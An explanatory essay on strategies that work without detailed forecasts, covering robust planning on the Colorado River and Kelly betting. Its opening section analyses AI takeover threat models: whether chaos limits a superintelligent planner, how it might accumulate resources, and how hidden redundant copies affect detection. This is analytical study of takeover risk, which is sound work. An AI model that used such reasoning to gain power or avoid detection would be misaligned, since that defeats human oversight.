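# Strategies that succeed across many possible futures without detailed forecasts

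## What it means to plan without forecasts, and why the question arose

A prediction-light strategy is a plan whose success does not depend on forecasting particular events. Six months of savings can help a household whether its boiler breaks or someone loses a job, and a hospital can buy a spare generator without predicting when the next power cut will happen. Such strategies matter most under what planners call deep uncertainty, where the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation or the probabilities of the outcomes. Military and water planners had worked on this problem long before anyone connected it with artificial intelligence. That connection arose from a dispute about how much intelligence helps a planner when the future is hard to foresee.

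### The argument from unpredictability

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue against the fear that an AI system with long-term goals of its own could overpower humanity. They accept that a system far better than today's humans in many fields may come to exist, and that AI may learn to carry out plans over years. But they doubt it would have enough of an advantage to take over, because its opponents would have their own AI tools for tasks such as writing code or working out how proteins fold. They call such tools short-term AI, because users can judge each output as soon as it exists. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a strategy for a long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman argue that a takeover would require long-term systems to dominate everyone who keeps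 to short-term ones.

Barak and Edelman doubt that this would happen, because skill improves forecasts only up to a certain horizon. In a complicated system, forecast error grows with the horizon until it levels off at the error of some crude rule, such as "expect the average for the season". A good forecaster beats a poor one by a wide margin before that point, but afterwards they do equally well because neither can improve on the crude rule. Weather behaves this way, and Barak and Edelman think that economies and politics do too, because they contain so many agents who are themselves hard to predict. They therefore expect greater intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-range strategy.

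Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms a manager can check, for instance that selling at a loss will raise market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so the board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because chance events in real life keep upsetting such long calculations.

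Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future heads of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. The executives later earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent. This is the weakest part of their case. A company that also wants charisma or stamina in its chief executive will end up choosing people with somewhat lower test scores, even if intelligence helps at every level. We also can't learn much from human scores about a system far outside the human range.

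A few months later AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, published some physics that bears on the same claim. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, reduces the pinball table to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. Now take two balls on parallel paths, separated by a tiny distance *d*. They strike the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and the two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/R. Since a ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, the bounce doubles this difference. The paths then spread apart over 5 cm or more, so that at the next disk

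new separation ≥ (2L/R) × *d* = 5*d*.

Twelve bounces multiply the initial error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error as wide as an atom grows to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that seemed to be heading for the centre of the next disk may miss it. Better instruments would not make the forecast reliable, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position means a less certain velocity. Even before that limit, greater precision adds few predictable bounces. A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets a player predict about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more.

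Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially with time, so each equal extension of a forecast requires several times more precision than the last. After about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than the historical averages for the place. They suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods.

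AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) rejects one kind of AI takeover story. In it, an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in the AI's victory. Such a plan is implausible because the outcome will depend on a chaotic process somewhere along the chain. But the page does not go as far as Barak and Edelman's conclusion. Humans do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence helps with the hard work of finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system. The gap in skill between humans and AI may therefore be smaller than one would expect, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero.

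### Control in place of prediction

Critics answered that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans: plans need predictions, chaos is common, and chaotic systems defeat prediction, so humans cannot achieve much by planning. Yet humans have travelled to the moon and live through winters in Antarctica. For the argument to limit a superintelligence in particular, its proponents would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist, which would also mean that human progress is almost over. This objection refutes the claim that chaos makes powerful planning impossible. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who claim only that the advantage over well-equipped humans would be small.

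The pinball example contains a better reply. Heninger concedes at the end of his essay that professionals do not try to follow the ball among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, hold it, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, which keeps it in the part of the table where they have control. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. So prediction is limited to twelve bounces, but this does not limit the score to a comparable degree.

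According to a long comment in the same discussion, the general reason is that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. The superheated gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but rather simple control systems hold it in place because they are very fast. Kapitza's pendulum is an even plainer example. It is a rigid pendulum that balances upside down as long as its pivot vibrates quickly enough, even though the device that shakes the pivot takes no measurements and does no calculations.

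A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that an agent cannot control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The objection is correct for the next step, since a pinball player who could not predict where the flipper would send the ball would have no control. But repeated short predictions can replace a long one. Suppose that the player could see the ball's position to within a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. A head-on bounce would increase the error to five millimetres, but the player would then look again and correct the ball's course, so the error would stay at about five millimetres throughout the game. Without the corrections, the error would exceed the radius of the disk at the second bounce.

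Control of this kind requires continual intervention: AI Impacts points out that someone who wants to steer the weather has to adjust the inputs every day. Another participant in the Omniscience discussion adds a difficulty that pinball does not present. If the system contains other controllers who react faster, they can cancel a clever intervention with much less intelligence than went into it, and they can become hard to predict by making some choices at random.

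A commenter in the same discussion turns the dispute into a question about strategy. The commenter suggests that anyone with a very capable planner would ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. If such plans can be good enough to beat rivals, Barak and Edelman's observation about foresight may be true and still give little protection.

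### How many responses a planner needs

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, what replaces foresight is described by a result that Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of different states something can take. A gardener who keeps a greenhouse at a steady temperature is a regulator, and must respond to disturbances such as frost, sun and wind. If the gardener responds the same way to two different disturbances, the greenhouse ends up in two different states. To hold it in one state, the gardener needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel.

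Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, gives the formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left over in whatever the regulator is trying to keep steady. K is buffering, the variety that disappears without anyone acting, as when thick walls even out the temperature. In bits, eight equally distinct disturbances have a variety of 3 and four responses have a variety of 2, so without buffering at least 1 bit remains, which means at least two different outcomes. Walls that absorb 1 bit reduce that minimum to zero.

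The gardener does not have to forecast which disturbance will come, or when, but must have all the responses ready beforehand, recognise the disturbance when it arrives, and know which response cancels it. Under Ashby's law, a planner can replace foresight with a large repertoire of responses or a thick buffer, both of which take resources to maintain. The law also explains why an intelligent opponent is so much worse than bad weather, since an opponent can look for a disturbance that the gardener has not prepared for.

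Popular versions of the law drop the K and claim that a controller must always match the variety of its surroundings. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this with the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, but it copes with a complicated environment because blind movement normally carries it somewhere better. However, because it finds food by wandering, a competitor that could see the food would get there first.

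### Four families of strategy

Robust planning is the first thing that many analysts think of when they cannot assign probabilities. A robust strategy does acceptably well in most of the futures considered, though it may be the best in none. Planners on the Colorado River look for such strategies by testing each plan against many simulated futures. To compare plans they can use regret, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded. Suppose there are three plans and three futures, with these payoffs:

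| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The best available payoffs in the three futures are 10, 10 and 6. Plan A falls short of them by 0, 8 and 5, plan B by 9, 0 and 4, and plan C by 3, 4 and 0. A planner who wants to minimize the largest shortfall, or regret, can choose C without using probabilities.

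Probabilities still matter if the planner has them. If Future 1 is 90 per cent likely and the other two are 5 per cent each, plan A yields 9.15 on average and plan C only 6.9, so a planner who insists on robustness gives up 2.25, about a quarter of the available return. When the other two futures are equally likely, A has the higher average return once the probability of Future 1 passes 60 per cent. Robust planning suits people who could not defend an estimate above or below that threshold, but it is a waste for those who know the probability is well above it.

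The result also depends, less visibly, on which futures are listed. If we add a fourth future in which A and B yield 10 and C yields nothing, C's largest regret rises to 10 while A's stays at 8. A becomes the recommended plan, although nobody has learned anything about the first three futures. Whoever draws up the list is still predicting what could happen, even without saying how likely any of it is.

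Hedging means spreading stakes over several futures so that none of them is ruinous. If the planner can put half the stake on plan A and half on plan B, the mixture yields 5.5, 6 and 1.5 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 4.5, almost as low as that of plan C. But in Future 3 the mixture yields only 1.5, while C yields 6. A hedge protects against a future only if one of its parts does well there, and neither A nor B does well in Future 3.

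Redundancy means keeping more units or routes than the job needs, so that the system still works if some fail. If each of three supply routes fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of an earthquake that closes every route at once, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. The risk of losing all three is then about 2.1 per cent, roughly 20 times higher, and adding a fourth route would hardly reduce it. Someone relying on redundancy does not need to predict which unit will break, but does need to be right that no single event will break them all.

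The remaining family is flexible resources, such as money, computing power or allies, which are useful for many purposes and in many futures. Their advantage is that the owner can decide late how to use them. A planner facing the futures in the table could hold cash, wait until it is clear which one has arrived, and then buy into the best plan for it at a premium of 2. The payoffs would be 8, 8 and 4. The largest regret would be 2, half that of plan C, and with Future 1 at 90 per cent the average payoff would be 7.8, which also beats C. On these numbers, flexibility is better than robustness by either measure. However, these payoffs depend on someone still selling the plan at a premium of 2 once everybody can see that it is the right one.

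### Particulars and regularities

That assumption is a forecast, though of a different kind from "Future 1 will happen". A particular is a single event, with its time, place and the people involved. A regularity is a pattern that holds across many particulars, such as "money will still buy things" or "some of the generators will start". All four families of strategies rely on regularities. When assessing a prediction-light strategy, it helps to ask which regularities it relies on and who could break them.

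Chaotic systems still have many regularities. Heninger and Johnson note that for the simpler ones, one can reliably predict the statistics of the motion even when one cannot predict the motion itself. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in a town on a particular day next spring, but the town's climate records give a fair idea of how many wet days to expect. Similarly, the designer of Kapitza's pendulum cannot follow every tremor of the rod but can still be confident that it will stay up.

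Contests of skill show the same division. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose moves an ordinary player cannot predict, although anyone can predict that it will win. The example is sound for chess, where the rules are fixed and thousands of games have established who is stronger. Extending it to the world at large assumes that an AI planner would have a comparable superiority there, which Barak and Edelman dispute.

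Regularities are not permanent, either. Money, for instance, has lost its value in hyperinflations. Heninger and Johnson describe non-stationary chaotic systems, whose statistics drift unpredictably, so past averages are a poor guide. Where rivals are involved, someone can also end a regularity deliberately, as when a bank freezes an account, a supplier refuses an order, or an ally changes sides.

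Wealth and technical knowledge can accumulate for decades without returning to an average, unlike the weather, where the effects of a warm week fade and don't change next year's temperatures. An actor can therefore aim to have more wealth and knowledge without predicting what the decade will bring. Barak and Edelman could answer that simple rules, such as "save and invest", capture most of this steady growth, and that humans can follow them as well as a machine can. That seems right, but it leaves open what happens when one party follows the same rule much faster than the others, or on a much larger scale.

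### Speed, detection and dominance

Most people who use prediction-light strategies want to survive or do reasonably well. An actor who wants to dominate needs what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. Because a lead is relative, the actor must compare its payoffs in the table with its rivals'. Plan C has the smallest maximum regret, but if one rival has staked everything on A and another on B, a planner who chose C comes second in both Future 1 and Future 2. With enough rivals making enough different bets, one of them will usually have guessed right. A planner who doesn't commit everything to the future that turns out to be real gives up some growth or time. A river authority can often accept that loss, but in a race it may decide who wins, unless the actor starts so far ahead, or grows so fast,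 that it still leads.

Detectability is how likely others are to notice a strategy while they can still stop it. Barak and Edelman touch on this when they say that planning a takeover might involve setting up many companies to earn large sums, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building secret laboratories. The companies and campaigns would gather flexible resources largely in public. An observer who sees this growth may misread its purpose, since many firms and parties want money and influence for ordinary reasons.

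Redundancy makes concealment harder. If a single hidden copy of something has a 1 per cent chance of being found in a given month, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies is found that month is 63 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. Redundancy exists to absorb the loss of one copy in a hundred, but if the finder also learns from that copy how to find the other ninety-nine, the discovery is a common-cause failure.

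## Colorado River planning: testing plans against many simulated futures

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western United States and north-western Mexico. Its managers' decisions about canals, desalination plants and cuts in water use have effects that last for decades, but nobody can forecast snowfall that far ahead. For a study published in 2012, they adopted robust decision making, a method from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Analysts who use it look for the conditions under which a plan would fail, rather than for the most likely future.

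### From one forecast to many futures

Planners have traditionally used the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then chosen the plan that does best in it. According to Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise the parties may argue about the projection instead of the plan, or agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Colorado River's main dams, adds that if the forecast is too gloomy, people pay for capacity or accept restrictions they didn't need.

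Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan. RAND used it to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had planned to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, without considering climate change. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above its best estimate. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out the plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

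The next step was to find out what those 120 cases had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. The managers could therefore decide whether they were willing to run the risk of that one combination without having to predict how the climate would change.

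RAND then tested revised versions of the plan. In one, the agency would take the same early steps, but every five years it would compare projected supply and demand and act if the gap had passed a set limit. This reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more surplus for dry years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. Most of the chosen plan's improvement came from monitoring, but the simulated agency always noticed the gap and acted on it, and a real agency may not do either.

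### The 2012 Basin Study

In 2010, the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven American states that share the river began a study of its next fifty years. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allots the states 15 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot covers an acre with water one foot deep and is about 326,000 gallons. Half goes to four upper states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and half to three lower ones (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. Two large reservoirs even out the supply. Lake Powell is behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead is further downstream, behind Hoover Dam.

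The study combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios of demand and two of reservoir operation, which makes 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from historical records, some from evidence about ancient climates, and others from climate models. For each future, the Bureau's computer model calculated month by month what would happen to the river and 12 reservoirs between 2012 and 2060. To pass the two main tests, the flow from the upper to the lower states had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

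Existing management failed these tests in many futures. The lower states were in danger when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Even a flow of exactly 15 million is 1.5 million less than the compact and the treaty allocate, before any water evaporates. The two conditions had also occurred together in the historical record. In the warmer climates that the models projected, the lower states could run short even with slightly more rain than the historical average. The upper states were in danger only in futures where the river's flow declined.

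The study then tested four portfolios of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse, and conservation on farms and in cities. Portfolio B prioritized reliable supply, and portfolio C prioritized the environment. Portfolio A combined all the measures in B and C, while portfolio D included only the measures found in both. In the futures with declining supply, A and B left the fewest years with Lake Mead critically low and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. C protected the lake less well and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. D contained the measures that most of the parties accepted, which limited both its cost and the number of shortages it could prevent.

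None of the portfolios was sufficient in every future. In follow-up work in 2015, Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow is around 30 per cent, the measures on the list will probably not be enough, and the basin will need something more drastic, such as water markets. The method was meant to avoid relying on probabilities, but planners must still judge whether the chance is well below 30 per cent, even if they don't need a precise figure.

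### Signposts in place of forecasts

The portfolios let managers add projects over time instead of building everything at once. A signpost is something planners watch, and a trigger is the reading at which they take the next step. Every year the simulated manager checked the levels of the two lakes and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set limits, the manager started the next measure on a list that ranked projects by how much water they yielded for their cost. One portfolio could therefore lead to different projects in different futures, without anyone having to predict which future would arrive. Signposts help river managers recognise a disturbance once it comes, as Ashby's gardener had to.

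Bloom compared such adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Existing management had the highest regret in dry futures, and building everything had the highest regret in wet ones, while the adaptive plans' regret was more balanced between the two. Earlier triggers led to fewer failures but a wider range of possible costs.

Setting a trigger also requires a forecast. A manager needs to know how fast the lake can fall and how long the work will take, though not when the drought will come. Suppose a lake can fall by 10 feet a year and a desalination plant takes six years to build. To keep the lake above 1,000 feet, the manager has to start building at 1,060 feet. If the lake can fall by 15 feet a year, the manager has to start at 1,090.

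It can also take decades of observations to tell one future from another. Bloom modelled a planner who in 2012 assigned a 50 per cent chance to declining supply, 25 per cent to a severe decline, and 25 per cent to everything else. The planner revised these figures as flow measurements came in. In a simulation where the river was heading for a severe decline, the planner had ruled out "everything else" by 2040 but was still not certain which of the two declines was under way. The difference would have mattered long before then, because in one of Bloom's example paths the basin adds or saves 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030 and has to raise this to more than 3.6 million in the following decade if the decline looks severe.

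### The river after 2012

The measures that the study had found worthwhile in most futures went ahead, and the basin's governments agreed on emergency steps in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the lakes kept falling. The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) concludes that the actions of the past two decades were "not sufficiently robust" to prevent the decline. The winter of 2025–2026 brought the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. By August 2026 the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

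Heavy autumn rain then raised Lake Powell by 22 feet in less than two months, from a record low in mid-September, according to KJZZ's *Even with heavy rainfall, Lake Powell is still about 6 feet lower* (2026). HPPR's *Antiquated dams are compounding the Colorado River crisis* (2026) reports that the lake was still only a quarter full on 1 November. It also cites six river experts who calculated that even if the coming winter's snowfall matched that of 2011, the best year of the century, the two lakes would hold only 40 per cent of what they held in 1999.

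Lake Mead was just below 1,040 feet in late November, above the 1,000 feet that the 2012 study treated as the limit. But KJZZ's *Feds planning Hoover Dam tests amid low water levels in Lake Mead* (2026) reports that 12 of Hoover Dam's 17 generators are not designed to run below 1,035 feet, a level the lake could reach as soon as spring 2027.

These events are little evidence against searching for failure conditions, since the study had identified the risk of a long drought on a river with too little water. The weak point was the step from warning to action. The simulation went straight from a low reading to the next project, without the agreement that seven states had to reach on who would give up water.

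### Planning for operations after 2026

Several of the main operating rules expired in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used the same methods to prepare their replacements. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes future flow as deeply uncertain. It judges each proposed set of rules by how well the rules meet their goals across a broad range of flows, and by which flows make them fail. RiverWare (2026) reports that modellers ran each set through 400 flow sequences for the final assessment. These came from four methods of projecting the river, each with known gaps. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains that the Bureau combined them to find the conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict future flow.

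One proposal included a signpost in its release rule. Each year Glen Canyon Dam would release 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. If that average is 12 million acre-feet, the dam releases 7.8 million, and if it is 9 million, the dam releases 5.85 million. Applying the rule requires no forecast. But when each year is drier than the one before, the average is higher than the current flow, so the rule works only while the lake holds enough water to make up the difference.

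In August 2026 the Interior Department chose a looser arrangement. It set broad limits for the ten years to 2036 and expects to issue new operating guidelines within them every two years. Its modelling covered yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet. Short periods make sense when the reservoirs have so little water left to absorb a mistake. However, farmers and cities will know less beforehand about what happens at a given lake level than they would with fixed triggers, because much of it is left to the next negotiation.

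Testing many plans does not ensure that any will pass. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Executive Summary*, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise storage in critically dry futures.

### What the model leaves out

Adding a fourth future to the earlier table of three plans changed which plan came out best. The choice of futures also affects success rates. Suppose a plan fails whenever the average flow is below 13 million acre-feet, and 100 of 400 simulated futures are this dry. The plan succeeds in 75 per cent of them. If the analysts add 200 more dry futures, its success rate falls to 50 per cent, although neither the plan nor the river has changed. The success rate is therefore not a probability of success. The failure condition, a flow below 13 million acre-feet, is the same in both samples, so it is the more trustworthy result, provided the sample includes futures both above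 and below that flow.

Testing a plan against more flow sequences can't reveal a cause of failure that the model leaves out. When Lake Powell is below 3,490 feet, water can leave it only through a lower set of outlets, and the Interior Department is unsure how well these would hold up under long use. In September 2026 the lake came within about 26 feet of that level. A model that assumed the outlets would always work could not have revealed this risk.

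The 23,508 futures in the 2012 study varied the river's flow, the demand for water and the operation of the reservoirs, but not the seven states' willingness to reach agreement. Unlike the river, its users react to a plan. Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* that the new federal plan takes 3.5 million acre-feet from the three lower states over two years and requires no cuts from the upper four. That is 1.75 million a year, not far below the 2.1 million in Bloom's example for 2030. The basin is thus saving roughly the planned amount, but by federal order and in a crisis.

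Nevada has sued the federal government, and Arizona's water department and the agency that runs the canal to Phoenix and Tucson have asked to join the case. The agency's head says that the upper states have for the first time let through less than 82.5 million acre-feet over ten years, a stricter limit than the 75 million in the 2012 study. *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* also reports the upper states' reply that the weather depleted the river, not them. The chair of the Colorado River Research Group writes in the preface to its *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), published in December, that the system for governing the river has collapsed and that judges are taking over from negotiators.

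### Adding an adversary

In military planning, one source of uncertainty is the enemy. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision making to the mix of munitions that armed forces should stock, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures. This result accounts for the enemy's behaviour only to the extent that the analysts included it in those futures. It doesn't guarantee that the strategy would work against an enemy who studies the stockpile and chooses the kind of war for which it is least suited.

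RAND's work on terrorism insurance treated an opponent's actions as part of the uncertain future. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended largely on two of them, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay for none of the uninsured losses. Almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion.

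The method worked well there because it exposed an assumption that few people would have defended. But the model represented terrorists only as a likelihood of attack, which the analysts varied independently of the policy they were testing. This is reasonable for insurance, since attackers are unlikely to choose a target based on who compensates its owner. It would be a poor assumption for munitions, because an enemy has good reason to respond to what the other side can destroy.

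A plan that succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated futures is reassuring if the plan has no influence on which future arrives. But an opponent who can choose the future will choose one of the other five. Planners can ask a separate team to play the enemy and add the attacks it finds to the list of simulated futures, but this protects them only against attacks the team thinks of. A guarantee against every possible reply needs a different kind of calculation, such as the one used in poker programs.

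### Time, money and publicity

The 2012 study took nearly three years, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012). Planning for operations after 2026 took longer, from the first public consultation in June 2022 to the decision in August 2026. Around 150 people spent two and a half years on the draft assessment alone, according to McNeece's *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (2026). Such delays are tolerable on a river that changes over decades, but the reserve still shrank during the negotiations.

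Some of the money goes on capacity that turns out to be unnecessary. Signposts reduce this waste but don't eliminate it, because a few dry years can lead planners to build a plant just before the rain returns. Waiting for stronger evidence saves money if the future is wet, but new capacity may come too late if the dry years continue.

The analysis was also public, although the seven states negotiated for years in closed meetings, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026). American law requires the government to publish its assessment of a decision like this, and the Bureau invited comments on the draft for more than six weeks. Publishing a plan's weaknesses is useful when the people who share a river need to agree, and it does not make a drought any worse. An enemy, however, could use the same list of failure conditions to choose where to attack.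 Even on the Colorado, publication gave opponents something to act on. Nevada went to court three days after the Interior Department (2026) announced its decision on 21 August, arguing among other things that the published assessment was inadequate.

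## Desert seeds and Kelly betting: what hedging costs in growth

The Colorado's managers can check a lake's level every year and change their plans, but a desert annual has only one season to grow and reproduce once its seed germinates, and in many years too little rain falls. Some species survive partly because a share of their seeds stays dormant in the soil while the rest come up. If drought kills every seedling, the dormant seeds can germinate in a later year. Biologists call this bet-hedging, where a trait lowers average success in the short term but also lowers the risk of dying out. As *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* explains, seeds from one plant may also come up at different times within a season, though that would not help if the whole season were dry.

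Cohen modelled the problem in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Each seed either germinates and produces new seeds, with the number depending on the year's conditions, or stays in the soil, where it may die. Cohen worked out what share of seeds should germinate for the population to grow fastest in the long run. The answer depends on how often each kind of year occurs, how many seeds a plant produces in it, and how well dormant seeds survive, so no one needs to know what kind of year is coming.

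### Why the average yield misleads

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each year's weather is independent of the last. A germinated seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90 per cent of dormant seeds survive a year. The average yield per seed is highest, at 5 seeds, when every seed germinates. But Rees (1994) points out that in cases like this, a plant without dormancy dies out the first time reproduction fails. A plant whose seeds never germinated would also die out, but more slowly.

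Over ten years, the population without dormancy has one chance in 1,024 of having only good years and growing to ten billion times its original size. In the other 1,023 cases, it goes extinct. The average over all possible decades is still almost a ten-millionfold increase because the one surviving population is so large.

The average is misleading because growth compounds. A population that grows tenfold one year and shrinks to a tenth the next is back where it started, even though the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. The long-run rate comes from multiplying the yearly factors together or, equivalently, adding their logarithms. If a share G of the seeds germinates, the population multiplies by 10G + 0.9(1 − G) in a good year and by 0.9(1 − G) in a bad one. Over many years about half will be good, so the logarithm of the population's size rises per year by about the average of the two factors'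 logarithms. The long-run yearly growth factor is therefore the square root of the product of the two factors.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.49 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 70% | 7.27 | 0.27 | 3.77 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
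| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

At 90 per cent, the average population size more than quadruples each year, but a typical population shrinks by about a tenth each year. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) describes more generally how the expected size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one.

All this assumes that a bad year hits every seedling at once. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, contrast drought with predation, which mostly strikes members of a herd separately. If each seedling had its own 50 per cent chance of failure, about half of a large population would succeed every year. Without dormancy, the population would then multiply by about 5 a year, and keeping seeds in the soil would only slow its growth.

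### The price of not knowing

With p for the chance of a good year, Y for the yield in a good year and s for the survival of dormant seeds, the best share to germinate is

G = (pY − s) / (Y − s).

In the example, the best share is (5 − 0.9) / (10 − 0.9), or about 45 per cent. If each plant yielded 100 seeds, it would be 49.5 per cent. Rees notes Cohen's finding that when yields are large, the best share is close to the chance of a good year.

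At 45 per cent the population multiplies by about 1.57 a year. A plant with a perfect forecast, whose seeds all germinate before good years and all stay dormant before bad ones, has a yearly growth factor of the square root of 10 × 0.9, which is 3.0. It reaches a thousand times its original number in a little over six years, while the hedging plant takes about 15. Its growth factor is 1.91 times the hedging plant's, a gap of about 0.93 bits a year, where one bit corresponds to a doubling.

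Hedging works without a forecast of which years will be good, but the share of seeds that germinates has to suit how often good years come. If the climate changes so that only one year in four is good, and 45 per cent of the seeds still germinate each year, the population shrinks by about 12 per cent a year. With the best share for the new climate, about 18 per cent, it would just about hold steady. This kind of hedge therefore relies on the frequency of good years staying roughly the same, so a lasting change in the climate can ruin it even though no single drought could.

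### Kelly's gambler

Ten years before Cohen's paper, an engineer's question about telephone lines led to the same mathematics. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy line transmits information, but the practical meaning of that rate depended on encoding messages in the best possible way. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked what the rate meant without any encoding. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they become common knowledge and can still bet at the original odds.

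The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything each time and doubles the money with every game. If the wire is right only 80 per cent of the time, staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.6 per game. But the chance of having any money left after ten games is only 11 per cent, and a gambler who keeps playing this way forever is certain to be ruined.

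Kelly therefore let the gambler stake a fixed fraction *f* of the current capital. If q is the chance that the wire is right, the long-run growth rate in bits per game is

q log₂(1 + *f*) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − *f*),

and it is highest when *f* = 2q − 1. With q at 80 per cent, the gambler stakes 60 per cent of the capital. A win multiplies it by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, so over many games it grows by about 21 per cent a game, or 0.28 bits.

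That is also how much information the wire carries. Two equally likely results amount to one bit of uncertainty. After a tip that is right 80 per cent of the time, 0.72 bits remain, so the tip has removed 0.28. Kelly showed that, under his assumptions, a tip raises the best achievable growth rate by exactly the amount of information it carries about the outcome. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, so the best stake is zero. The same applies to a long-range forecast that has become no better than the seasonal average, and Barak and Edelman expect all forecasters to reach that point eventually.

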